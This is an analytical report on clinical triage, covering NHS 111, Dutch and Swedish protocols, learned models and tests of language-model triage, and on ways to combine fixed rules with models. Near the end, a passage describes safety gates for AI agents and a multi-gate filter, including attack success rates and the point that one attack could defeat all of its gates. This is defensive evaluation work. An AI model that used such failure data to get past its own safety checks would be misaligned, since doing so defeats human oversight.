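In England, the triage rules and the patients changed at the same time. NHS 111 received almost three million calls in March 2020, twice as many as in March 2019, and NHS Pathways issued several new versions of its questions for suspected Covid-19. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) followed 40,261 adults in Yorkshire and the Humber who called between March and June 2020. Of these, 1,200 died or needed organ support within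 30 days. Triage had recommended an ambulance or urgent assessment for 74.2% of those 1,200, and had recommended neither for 61.5% of the other callers (its specificity).

For calls after 2 June, when a new version came into use, sensitivity was 85.7% (confidence interval 76.9% to 91.7%) and specificity was 51.5%. The new version also added loss of taste or smell as a sign of Covid-19. Because that symptom helps to identify the infection rather than judge how dangerous it is, adding it may have brought different people into the study. The first wave was also ending. Although this looks like another upward revision, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the difference came from the rules.

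England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch opened an investigation into NHS 111's response to these callers. Patient and public representatives were worried that its advice "did not fully respond to the severity of the reported symptoms". Marincowitz and colleagues found some support for that concern. Of the 24,335 people whom NHS 111 had advised to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, about 310 died or needed organ support. They were 1.3% of the people given this advice, but about a quarter of everyone who became that ill. Some may have been well enough to stay at home when they called, and sensitivity rose to 81.4% when the researchers counted only deaths and organ support within three days.

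The study also found that triage gave too little weight to repeat calls. Among patients who died or needed organ support, those who had called three or more times had about four times the odds of a low rating on their first call. This may be partly because people who are told to stay at home call again if they get worse. The link remained when the researchers used the last rating before death or organ support instead, but that estimate was very imprecise. They reported the finding to the NHS 111 provider so that it could take repeat calls into account.

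### Workload, targets and audits

Workload could shift ratings in either direction. A rushed nurse might accept a cautious rating to avoid an argument with the software, or lower the urgency because no appointments are left. Gottwald and colleagues mention a busy schedule as one reason a nurse might overrule the NTS. Kruyswijk raises as open questions how workload affects triage, and whether the regular scoring of nurses' calls and the health inspectorate's reaction to serious incidents also affect it. The Dutch studies of rising urgency did not answer these questions. Jansen and colleagues did find that urgency rose in much the same way whether or not a centre had a doctor assigned to supervise triage.

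Audits might stop staff from drifting away from a protocol, but the evidence is thin. The Bonn hospital audited its triage three times a year, and its nurses' agreement with an expert scored 0.954, where 1 is perfect. Gräff and colleagues measured this agreement only once, on 167 patients and against a single expert, so they cannot show that the audits caused it.

Dutch audits check whether nurses properly record changes to the computed level. Rijpkema and colleagues found that nurses made fewer such changes in 2019 than in the two years before, and seven nurses in a discussion group credited better rules and better interviewing. But the study grew from nine organisations to 13 in 2019, which could also have lowered the average. Fewer changes also don't necessarily mean that the ratings had become more accurate.

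An audit that scores how closely staff follow the protocol can restore compliance, but compliance improves accuracy only where the protocol is better than the staff's own judgment. If the rules are too cautious, stricter compliance will produce more false alarms, and the auditor won't notice without knowing what happened to the patients.

### What an AI gate has to log

Suppose an AI gate passed 10% of conversations to a person in January and 15% in June. To find out why the share rose, its developer needs to know, for each conversation, the version of the rules, their inputs, their output, the final output after any override, and what happened to the user.

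With the inputs stored, the developer can run June's rules on January's conversations. If those rules would have escalated 13% of them, the revision accounts for about three of the five percentage points, and the rest comes from differences in the conversations or in what staff did afterwards. The Quebec researchers were able to compare local and standard priorities because the records kept each call's original code separately from its local priority. They could use the same method to see what priorities the 2021 calls would have received under the 2023 levels.

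| What changed | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| **The rules** | The new version gives different outputs for the same stored inputs |
| **How staff use them** | Staff change more or fewer of the computed outputs, or enter different inputs for similar conversations |
| **The local edition** | Two sites' versions give different outputs for the same inputs |
| **The users** | The same version receives a different mix of inputs, and a different share of users turn out to have emergencies |

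The version number has to cover everything that can change an output. Rijpkema and colleagues included only centres that used a particular software package, because it installed NTS updates automatically and made them available to nurses immediately. If an AI gate uses a language model to fill in a rule's conditions, replacing that model can change the inputs to the rules while the rules stay the same, so the developer also has to log the model's version and the user's own words.

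Gaps in the log can make these comparisons impossible. *Triagesystemen geen oorzaak recente toename spoedinzetten* (2019), a Dutch study of the rise in emergency ambulance trips, lists incomplete call records among its obstacles. Staff also sometimes overrule a protocol without recording it, so a change in their behaviour looks like a change in the patients.

Outcomes are the hardest data to collect, especially for users the gate did not escalate. Without them, the developer could work out that new rules caused most of the rise in the escalation rate from 10% to 15%, but not whether any of the extra escalations involved emergencies.

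## How well learned models triage, alone and as advice to staff

Small statistical models separated dangerous calls from harmless ones better than the telephone protocol did when tested on records of past Dutch callers. In two trials where staff saw a model's advice, their decisions improved less than they would have if staff had always followed it. Language models that triaged alone gave very different results from one test to the next, and in several tests they rated many of the most urgent cases as less urgent than they were.

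### Small models against the Dutch protocol

A learned model can be simple enough to calculate on paper. Researchers used data on earlier patients to develop the Marburg Heart Score and the INTERCHEST score, both meant to help family doctors rule out coronary artery disease in patients with chest pain. For the Marburg score, the doctor adds one point for each of five features the patient has. The INTERCHEST score uses six features and subtracts a point if pressing on the chest reproduces the pain. With its points fixed, each score is a deterministic rule, but unlike a Manchester flowchart, it adds signs together.

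The chest pain questions in the Netherlands Triage Standard (NTS) came from expert consensus, and nobody validated them before nurses began using them. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* (Manten, De Clercq and colleagues, 2022) calculated both scores for 1,433 adults who had called an out-of-hours centre in Alkmaar about chest pain in 2017. Within six weeks, 235 of them had died or been diagnosed with an urgent condition such as a heart attack.

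In *Development and internal validation of a diagnostic prediction model for life-threatening events*, Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2025) built a model for calls about shortness of breath, a complaint the NTS handles badly. They used 1,952 calls from September 2020 to August 2021, of which 329 involved a life-threatening event. The model estimates the probability of such an event from eight facts: the patient's age, sex, cough, fever, wheezing and inability to speak in full sentences, whether it is night, and whether someone else is making the call.

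| Callers | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chest pain** | NTS | 83% | 42% |
| **Chest pain** | Marburg score of 2 or more | 82% | 59% |
| **Chest pain** | INTERCHEST score of 2 or more | 82% | 62% |
| **Shortness of breath** | NTS | 56% | 61% |
| **Shortness of breath** | Model, cutoff at 25% risk | 54% | 82% |
| **Shortness of breath** | Model, cutoff at 17% risk | 69% | 69% |
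| **Shortness of breath** | Model, cutoff at 10% risk | 89% | 48% |

The INTERCHEST score would have avoided 231 of the protocol's false alarms and missed three additional urgent cases, or 77 false alarms avoided per extra miss. The three extra misses could easily be due to chance. Among heart attacks and unstable angina alone, the Marburg score missed 21 of 98 cases, compared with 14 for the NTS and 11 for INTERCHEST.

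These comparisons favour the scores in some ways. Manten and colleagues chose the cutoff of two points after seeing how each cutoff performed on the same callers. They also compared the scores with the level the software computed rather than the nurses' final level, which caught more emergencies than the software's in the earlier Dutch study of chest discomfort. INTERCHEST includes the doctor's first impression of the patient, and the researchers used the triage assistant's impression instead, so some of the score's accuracy may come from human judgment.

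However, nobody had systematically asked these callers about the features the scores use. The researchers assumed a feature was absent if the record didn't mention it, so a nurse who asked about every feature might get better results.

The breathlessness model gives a probability, so a service can choose its cutoff with the threshold formula. A cutoff of 10% suits a service that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. At that cutoff, the model would have caught about 110 more emergencies than the NTS among these callers and raised about 210 more false alarms, or roughly two for each extra emergency. At 25%, it would have caught about as many emergencies as the NTS with about 340 fewer false alarms. The model therefore distinguishes emergencies from other calls better than the NTS does, and its gains do not come only from a lower threshold.

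Part of the improvement comes from facts the nurse learns without asking, such as whether the patient is the one calling. Someone else had made the call for 74% of the dangerously ill patients and 46% of the others. The patient's medical history, which takes time to ask about, did not measurably improve the model once it had the other facts.

Spek and colleagues tested the model only on the callers whose data they had used to build it, and they applied a statistical correction because such a test overstates accuracy. In about a third of the recordings, nobody mentioned whether the patient was wheezing, and the researchers filled such gaps with estimates. The calls also date from the pandemic, so cough and fever may be weaker signs of danger in other years. The team wants the model tested on later callers before anyone builds it into the NTS.

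### An alarm for cardiac arrest

More accurate advice helps patients only if staff act on it. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether dispatchers in Copenhagen would act on such advice. The model analysed the speech in emergency calls and recalculated every second the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest.

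Over 16 months, the model processed 169,049 calls, 1,110 of them about a cardiac arrest. It detected 85.0% of the arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Its specificity was lower, at 97.4% compared with the dispatchers' 99.6%. Because fewer than one call in 100 was about an arrest, only 17.8% of the model's alerts were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

Whenever the model detected a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomized whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The main analysis covered the 654 calls in which the patient really was in arrest.

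| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrests** | 318 | 336 |
| **Dispatcher recognised the arrest** | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| **Average time to recognition** | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| **Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation** | 64.8% | 61.9% |

These differences could all be due to chance. The alert appeared about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised the arrest, yet dispatchers who saw it were no faster to recognise the arrest. In 22 calls, the alert was on screen and the dispatcher never recognised the arrest.

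Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and regret not training them more. But the design also left little room for improvement, because the trial included only cardiac arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of these without help. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but the largest possible improvement was 9.5. Their results are compatible with anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of nearly seven points.

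The model also missed about 165 arrests, and these calls never entered the trial. The trial therefore cannot show whether dispatchers who had grown used to the alerts became slower to suspect an arrest when no alert appeared.

If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to patients who were not in arrest, about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. A service might accept that ratio, because bystanders need to start resuscitation at once when someone is in arrest. But more than four alerts in five were false, so a dispatcher who ignored an alert was usually right.

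### Who gets the next ambulance

Dispatchers in a Swedish trial had an easier choice. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied moments when at least two patients were waiting for one available ambulance. Nurses using rule-based software had already given all these patients a low priority, so the model could affect only who got the ambulance first. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button. In about half of these situations, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and could choose a different patient.

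The model used 2,367 variables, including the answers recorded in the rule-based software and 1,432 words and word pairs from free-text notes. It predicted outcomes such as hospital admission and an abnormal first examination by the crew. The researchers judged the decisions by a different measure, an early warning score based on the vital signs the crew measured on arrival. A decision counted as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the highest score or if the scores were tied.

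| How the ambulance was assigned | Correct |
|---|---|
| **At random** | 55.7% |
| **By dispatchers without the model's advice** | 62.5% |
| **By dispatchers with the model's advice** | 68.3% |
| **By always following the model** | 72.2% |

With the advice, dispatchers improved about 60% as much as they would have by always following it. They chose the model's marked patient in 80.9% of the 660 situations. Based on the published totals, the model's choice would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs in the other 126 or so.

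Dutch nurses who overruled the NTS on possible strokes found emergencies that the software had rated too low, whereas Swedish dispatchers who departed from the model made worse choices on average. One possible reason is that the model already used what staff had typed about the patient, so they had less to add. But the comparison with full compliance was not part of the original plan, and the early warning score leaves out pain and other things a dispatcher may reasonably consider.

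The screen also showed the model's confidence in red or orange. The model's choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of the others, but dispatchers followed it at nearly the same rate in both, 81.7% and 80.3%. They could have gained from the colours only by overruling the model more selectively.

The main result is fragile. The odds of a correct decision were 1.28 times as high with advice, but the confidence interval ran from 1.00 to 1.63. Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether the result is statistically significant. They planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may also have repeated a comparison in the hope of seeing the advice. The researchers excluded 350 attempts for breaking the protocol, and 200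 of those had first been assigned to the group without advice.

The different results in Copenhagen and Sweden make sense if staff weigh the burden of following advice. In Sweden, the ambulance was going to one of the waiting patients anyway, so following the model used no extra resources. The dispatcher had also asked for the comparison. In Copenhagen, the alert came unrequested in the middle of a call and was usually false, and acting on it required a full emergency response.

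Few researchers have run trials like these. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* classed five studies as dispatch support, and only one of them was a randomised trial.

According to the medical reference service epocrates, a 2025 study of emergency departments by Nover and colleagues also found that adding nurses' predictions to a model's was no better than using the model alone. At triage, the nurses predicted which patients would need admission and identified 64.8% of those later admitted, while the model identified 70.8%. But admission is a poor stand-in for urgency, so nurses may still notice things about urgent patients that the model misses.

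### Language models in a conversation that unfolds

Researchers usually test language models on finished hospital records, for which a nurse has already asked the questions and decided what to write down. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (September 2026), Srirag, Zhao and colleagues instead gave models increasingly long parts of a conversation between a nurse and a patient.

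The researchers used software to generate 425 conversations from real emergency department records, each with a known level on the Emergency Severity Index. Two clinicians wrote another 50. The models rated each patient after the first four utterances, which covered the main complaint, and at four later points as the history and vital signs came in. The models' instructions included the Index's rules.

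The table shows agreement with the known level for the generated conversations. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and large errors count more than small ones.

| Model | Finished record | Opening complaint only | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| **Gemma 4, larger version** | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
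| **Gemma 4, smaller version** | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| **Qwen 3.5, larger version** | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| **Qwen 3.5, smaller version** | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

None of the models clearly improved after the opening complaint, and both Qwen models got measurably worse. Scores were higher on the clinician-written conversations, ending at 0.48 to 0.63, but again did not clearly improve after the opening complaint. Turning on step-by-step reasoning did not help either, and it lowered Claude's final score on the generated conversations from 0.35 to 0.29.

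Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the chief complaint. As evidence, they report that deleting the first four utterances changed the ratings, while deleting later ones made almost no difference. Their detailed results support anchoring more strongly for some models than for others. When the models still had the rest of the conversation, deleting the opening lowered the final scores of Claude, GPT-5.5 and the larger Gemma by only about 0.01 to 0.02, which could be chance. These three models could apparently work out the complaint from what came later. The evidence that extra information did not improve the ratings is stronger than the evidence that the opening words determined them.

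Claude and GPT-5.5 both found the same warning signs, an average of 3.8 per generated conversation at the most urgent level and 1.8 at the least urgent. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct level had typically fallen to between a half and a sixth of its starting value by the end of the conversation.

Every model also undertriaged patients at level 1, the most urgent. Ratings clustered at levels 2 and 3 whatever the true level. The models' ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the known levels, so a majority vote among them would not correct the error. Swiss nurses showed the same pattern when they rated the Index's practice cases.

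In another test, the models could wait for more of the conversation before committing to a level. Three clinicians who did the same task on 50 generated conversations waited longer and scored 0.89 to 0.94, while the best model, the larger Gemma, scored 0.30.

The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high, given that the Swiss nurses got many of the practice cases wrong and the levels in hospital records come from nurses who also make mistakes. Software that generates a conversation from a record with a known level may leave clues to that level in the text, and experienced clinicians could pick them up. The three clinicians also became co-authors of the paper. The models still did far worse on the same text, but the gap might be smaller with real patients.

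### Tuning a system to catch emergencies

Developers can push a language model towards higher triage ratings. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues, June 2026) shows how far this can go and what can go wrong. The researchers had an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, repeatedly rewrite small programs that controlled how the same model answered triage cases. After each round, they kept the programs that scored best, with overall accuracy counting for 85% of the score and the share of emergencies caught for 15%.

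The study used 45 well-known written cases, divided equally between emergencies, problems that need a doctor but are not emergencies, and problems people can manage at home. The best program written at the start caught nine of the 15 emergencies (60%). After tuning, the best program caught 97%, averaged over repeated runs. Overall accuracy rose from 77.3% to 87.1%, although accuracy in each of the two less urgent groups fell by a few percentage points.

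These results overstate the program's performance because the researchers tuned and scored it on the same cases. It raised few extra false alarms on those cases. On 48 cases that another team had written, it caught every emergency, but its accuracy was only 75.1% because it rated many non-urgent cases as emergencies.

A second experiment had a proper separation between tuning and testing. The researchers tuned programs on hospital records and tested them on 2,000 others. Programs written by hand had caught only 16% to 30% of patients at level 1 of the Emergency Severity Index. The best tuned program overall caught 53%, and its exact accuracy was 62%. Another program caught 80% of level 1 patients, but its exact accuracy was 54%. (The records included patient histories taken from discharge notes, which may contain facts that nobody knew at triage.)

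The program that caught 80% then failed on the written cases from outside the hospital, rating every patient as an emergency. One of its rules treated a missing blood pressure reading as zero. Hospital records usually include blood pressure, so the fault had done little harm during tuning. A search that rewards caught emergencies is unlikely to remove such a rule, because the rule seems usefully cautious on the tuning data.

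### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026. The next month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported a stress test of the tool's advice. The researchers entered 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions each, producing 960 responses.

ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies too low. Three physicians had independently agreed that these patients needed emergency treatment, Medical Economics reports. The tool handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly. But it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and patients whose breathing was about to fail to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy told Digital Health that the tool struggled where "the danger is not immediately obvious".

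It also made the opposite mistake, sending about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to DHInsights (2026). The epocrates summary *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives error rates of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies, but these are almost certainly the shares the tool got right. An emergency can only be misjudged by rating it too low, so if the tool rated 52% too low, it rated 48% correctly.

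When symptoms were played down in a case, the odds of a move towards less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high, epocrates reports. A nurse who suspected a caller of playing down symptoms could ask more questions. The researchers found no significant effect of the patient's race, gender or barriers to care, but the study could not rule out differences large enough to matter, according to the abstract reprinted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

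In some cases, the tool's explanation correctly described the danger, but its advice was to wait. DHInsights gives the example of a patient with signs of early respiratory failure. Srirag and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the warning signs models identified and the triage levels they assigned. A developer who checks only whether a model's explanation mentions the right dangers could therefore miss a serious error in its advice.

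ChatGPT Health is also meant to show a banner with details of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline, when a user describes thoughts of self-harm. Medical Economics reports that the banner appeared inconsistently. The message is fixed, so the unreliable part is the step that decides when to show it.

The 52% result shows that a product already in public use could fail on serious conditions that doctors agreed were emergencies. It does not estimate the share of real emergencies the tool misses, because the researchers designed the cases to stress the tool, and a case it consistently got wrong could count up to 16 times.

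### Results for newer models

Language models have improved on some triage tests. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* was an early study of 37 emergency department patients. Doctors judged ChatGPT 3.5's advice unsafe for 41% of patients and ChatGPT 4.0's for 22%, compared with 14% for the symptom checker Ada.

More recent models did better in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated urgency too low in 4.7% of 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. All three rated it too high in between 5% and 7% of responses, so they did not avoid misses simply by rating everyone high. They rated urgency too low more often when the risk was high, as the last three rows of this table show.

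| System | Test cases | Most urgent or high-risk cases rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-120b, hand-written programs** | 2,000 hospital records | 70–84% |
| **gpt-oss-120b, three best tuned programs** | The same 2,000 records | 20–47% |
| **ChatGPT Health** | 60 written cases under 16 conditions | 52% |
| **Grok 4.1** | 50 high-risk breathing responses | 22% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 50 high-risk breathing responses | 16% |
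| **ChatGPT-5.5** | 50 high-risk breathing responses | 8% |

Readers cannot rank the systems from the table, because the teams chose different cases and defined urgency differently. Each model had only 50 high-risk responses, so ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is four errors.

The choice of test can affect a score more than the choice of model. ChatGPT-5.5 scored 0.92 for weighted agreement with the reference levels on the breathing questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.33 on the generated triage conversations. The two scores use different urgency scales. Srirag and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.5's extended reasoning for their main test, though switching it on did not raise its final score.

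## Ways to combine fixed rules with a learned model

Developers can combine a fixed rule with a learned model by escalating a case when either one flags it, by escalating only when both do, or by using the model to read the text and the rule to set the urgency. Escalating on either flag catches more emergencies than requiring both, but it also raises more false alarms. Dividing the work between the model and the rule improved accuracy in three recent studies. In two of them, most of the improvement came from giving the model the written rules rather than from using the rule to set the urgency.

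### How the errors combine

Suppose a fixed rule has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, and a learned model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. If their errors are independent, a system that escalates a case when either one flags it misses an emergency only when both miss it. The chance of that is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so the system's sensitivity is 0.98. It does not escalate a non-urgent case only when neither flags it, so its specificity is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54.

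A system that flags a case only when both the rules and the model flag it has a sensitivity of 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 and a specificity of 1 − (0.40 × 0.10) = 0.96. The table applies these figures to 1,000 cases, 100 of them emergencies.

| Escalates when | Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The rule fires** | 0.90 | 0.60 | 10 | 360 |
| **The model fires** | 0.80 | 0.90 | 20 | 90 |
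| **Either fires** | 0.98 | 0.54 | 2 | 414 |
| **Both fire** | 0.72 | 0.96 | 28 | 36 |

Adding the model's flags to the rule's finds 8 more emergencies than the rule alone but raises 54 more false alarms, about 7 for each extra emergency. Requiring the model to confirm the rule's flags avoids 324 false alarms but misses 18 more emergencies, so it avoids 18 false alarms for each extra miss. A service that considers a miss as bad as 19 false alarms should therefore escalate on either flag. It should also prefer the rule alone to requiring both flags, but only narrowly, because 18 is just below 19.

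In practice, the rule's errors and the model's errors are seldom independent. If the model catches only emergencies that the rule already catches, the sensitivity of "either" stays at 0.90 and the model adds only false alarms. If it catches every emergency the rule misses, the sensitivity of "either" reaches 1.00. The sensitivity of "both" can likewise range from 0.70 to 0.80.

The rule and the model are likely to miss some of the same emergencies, because a patient who describes a heart attack as indigestion can mislead both. Using several models may not help much, since the language models that Srirag and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than with the correct triage levels. Developers can measure the overlap by running the model on the emergencies that the rule missed. If the model catches only 20% of those, the combined sensitivity is 0.92 instead of 0.98.

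### A rule floor

With a rule floor, the rule and the model each rate the urgency of the user's message, and the system uses the higher rating. The model can therefore raise the rule's rating but not lower it.

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India that works much like this. It first checks each message against fixed patterns for explicit danger signs, such as severe bleeding or not feeling the baby move. If no pattern matches, a second component compares the meaning of the message with known descriptions of symptoms. If either check finds a match, the woman receives a reply that experts wrote in advance. All other messages go to a language model, which writes an answer but can still escalate.

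In a test on 150 questions based on invented patients, the chatbot escalated 78 of the 90 emergencies (86.7%) and 9 of the 60 other questions (15%). It caught 95.6% of the emergencies that needed help immediately and 77.8% of those that needed it the same day. A question counted as caught whether the early checks or the language model escalated it, so these figures don't measure how much the model added to the rules.

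The team also ran the chatbot on 781 real questions from women. Three experts reviewed the 17 that triggered a prewritten reply and agreed with all four emergency escalations. The paper presents this as zero missed emergencies, but nobody in that review checked the other 764 questions for emergencies.

The chatbot had refused the remaining 13 of the 17 as off-topic. The experts thought two of those refusals were wrong, including one about a vaguely described pain that might have been a crisis. A floor therefore has to override every other route through the system, including refusals. The prewritten replies were also all in English, so a woman who wrote in Hindi or Assamese could receive the most urgent message in a language she hadn't used.

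The best triage evidence for a floor is that the Dutch nurses' overrides, which were mostly upward, caught many strokes and heart problems that the software had rated too low. A floor lets a model make the same kind of correction but prevents it from mistakenly lowering a rating. However, the nurses could hear callers breathing and ask them more questions. A model that reads the same typed message as the rule can only add a better understanding of the wording.

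A floor also prevents the model from correcting a rule that is too cautious. If a committee keeps raising urgency levels, as Quebec's did, every increase reaches the user.

### Gates outside medicine

Developers of AI agents use similar combinations to stop dangerous actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a gate that checks what an agent is about to do with a software tool. Fixed rules block some actions outright, and a language model provides a second assessment of the rest.

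Adding the model cut the share of dangerous actions that the gate missed from 6.4% to 0.3%, but raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8% of safe actions. The model caught about 95% of the dangerous actions that the rules had missed, so the two rarely missed the same ones. The number of false alarms for each additional dangerous action caught depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 100 were dangerous, adding the model would catch about 6 more dangerous actions in every 10,000 actions and raise about 267 more false alarms, or about 44 for each additional dangerous action caught.

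The share of actions that got the right verdict fell from 95.4% to 90.5%. The researchers attribute the fall to extra false alarms, because safe actions outnumber dangerous ones. But false alarms rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which cannot explain a fall of 4.9 points. Since the possible verdicts also include a warning and a request for review, the rest of the fall probably comes from mixing up those verdicts. The researchers suggest letting the model escalate only when the rules give no clear verdict.

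False alarms also accumulate when any one of a filter's several gates can block a request. Four gates that each wrongly refuse 2% of harmless requests, independently of one another, would together refuse 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter with four gates, which examine the purpose of a request, any authority the user claims, the direction of the conversation and the draft answer. The filter refused 8% of 120 harmless prompts worded to look harmful.

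Most of those mistaken refusals came from the gate that checks the draft answer, and without it the filter refused only 2%. But that gate also caught the most harm that the others had let through. On the hardest set of attacks, removing it raised the attacks' success rate from 14% to 32%.

One small language model runs all four gates, so a single successful attack on it could defeat all of them, as Guida and colleagues acknowledge. Triage protocols are little help in understanding this risk because few patients try to get around them.

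Keyword rules can also reduce the number of cases a model has to judge. In *InvisibleBench*, Madad (2025) uses them to grade conversations between AI systems and people who care for relatives. The keywords catch plain violations, such as a chatbot offering a diagnosis, and a language model then judges less direct wording. Madad, who works for a company that makes AI for caregivers, reports that the keywords catch 60% to 70% of violations. The paper also reports that they reduce calls to the model by about 40% with no loss of accuracy, but it gives no data for either claim.

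Suppose keywords catch 65% of violations. If the model catches 90% of the rest, the two together catch 96.5%, but if it catches only half of the rest, the total is 82.5%. The violations that keywords miss are the hardest to recognise, so a developer who tested the model on all violations, including the obvious ones, would overestimate how many the combination catches.

Madad also recommends fixed rules for recognising crises, because four leading models scored only 11.8% to 44.8% on safety. Those scores reflect the quality of the response as well as whether the model detected the crisis, and the study didn't test a fixed rule on the same conversations. In some of the conversations, the person only hints at a crisis, which a keyword rule would probably miss too.

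### A cautious rule, then a check that can lower the rating

A service can also use a very sensitive rule to flag cases, then have a model or a person review only those cases, which the reviewer may downgrade. An emergency is treated as urgent only if the rule flags it and the reviewer does not downgrade it, so this is the "both" row of the table, which has high specificity and low sensitivity.

If the rule catches 90% of emergencies and the service aims to catch at least 85% overall, the reviewer can wrongly lower no more than about one in 18 of the emergencies the rule flags. A developer should measure the reviewer's error rate on flagged cases, because the mix of cases there differs from the mix across the whole service. In the example above, emergencies are 10% of all cases but 20% of those the rule flags.

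NHS 111's second assessment is the largest test of this arrangement. Its clinicians removed many false alarms but also downgraded many very sick callers, and some clinicians downgraded callers far more readily than others. One model with one threshold would be more consistent than a group of clinicians, but the threshold could still be wrong.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) reanalyses the ChatGPT Health stress test and argues that a language model asked to triage always weighs missed emergencies against needless referrals, even if nobody has told it how. A model that rates an emergency too low may have failed to recognise the danger, or it may have recognised it but set too high a threshold for escalation. Better medical knowledge would fix only the first problem. Developers could fix the second by having the model estimate the probability of an emergency and applying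 their own threshold to that estimate.

The comparison with NHS 111 is weakest when the reviewer has no new information. A clinician who calls a patient back can ask more questions and may learn that the chest pain began after the patient lifted a sofa, but a model that rereads the original message uses the same text as the rule, even if it reaches a different result.

Developers can limit the damage by restricting which ratings the reviewer may lower. Lowering a rating that is usually too high, such as "very urgent" for Dutch children, is fairly safe. It is unwise to let the reviewer lower a rating triggered by signs of immediate danger.

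### A model that fills in the conditions of a written rule

In this design, a language model reads the patient's own words and records which conditions are present, and a written rule uses those conditions to assign an urgency level. Srirag and colleagues' results suggest why this might work, since their models identified warning signs but then assigned the wrong level.

*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to guidelines that telephone nurses use. The model, GPT-5.2, reads a short note of a call, selects one of 314 guidelines and answers each of that guideline's questions with yes or no. The questions are ordered from most to least urgent, and the first yes determines the recommendation. As on a Manchester flowchart, anything the note doesn't mention counts as absent.

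The team compared this system with three simpler uses of the same model on 566 written cases.

| Method | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model alone** | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| **Model with web search** | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| **Model given the selected guideline to read** | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| **Model answers the questions, rule decides** | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Reading the guideline accounts for 43 of the 48 percentage points between the top and bottom rows. The model alone was also at a disadvantage because it had to choose among 14 recommendations without the text that distinguishes them. When the researchers asked it only for one of five broad urgency levels, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 96% for the full system.

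The test also favoured the system because the company that owns the guidelines wrote the cases, designing each one to test a particular question in a particular guideline. The researchers' employer develops software for that company. The researchers acknowledge that testing the system on such cases is circular. On 50 of the cases, which the company has made public, the system scored 98% and a panel of five nurses scored 94.4%, a gap of about two cases.

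The system did much worse on cases written by other researchers, getting 41% right in one set of 43 and 58% in another set of 37. In more than half of its errors on the first set, it failed to reach any recommendation, while on the second it mostly chose the wrong level. Clinical experts thought these cases gave too little information to decide without asking a question, which the system cannot do. Real patients also leave out information, so the low scores may be a better guide to how the system would handle their messages. The team is developing a version that can ask questions.

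The decision step mattered more for smaller models. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, studied lung cancer treatment planning instead of triage. They gave a language model and a rule program the same structured facts about each patient, so neither had to interpret a medical record. Each then chose which part of a treatment guideline applied.

| How the choice was made | Agreement with the clinicians' plans |
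|---|---|
| **Model, given only a list of options** | 38.3% |
| **Model, also given the guideline's rules** | 59.5% |
| **The same, with step-by-step reasoning** | 58.3% |
| **The same, with nine worked examples** | 35.4% |
| **Rule program** | 79.9% |

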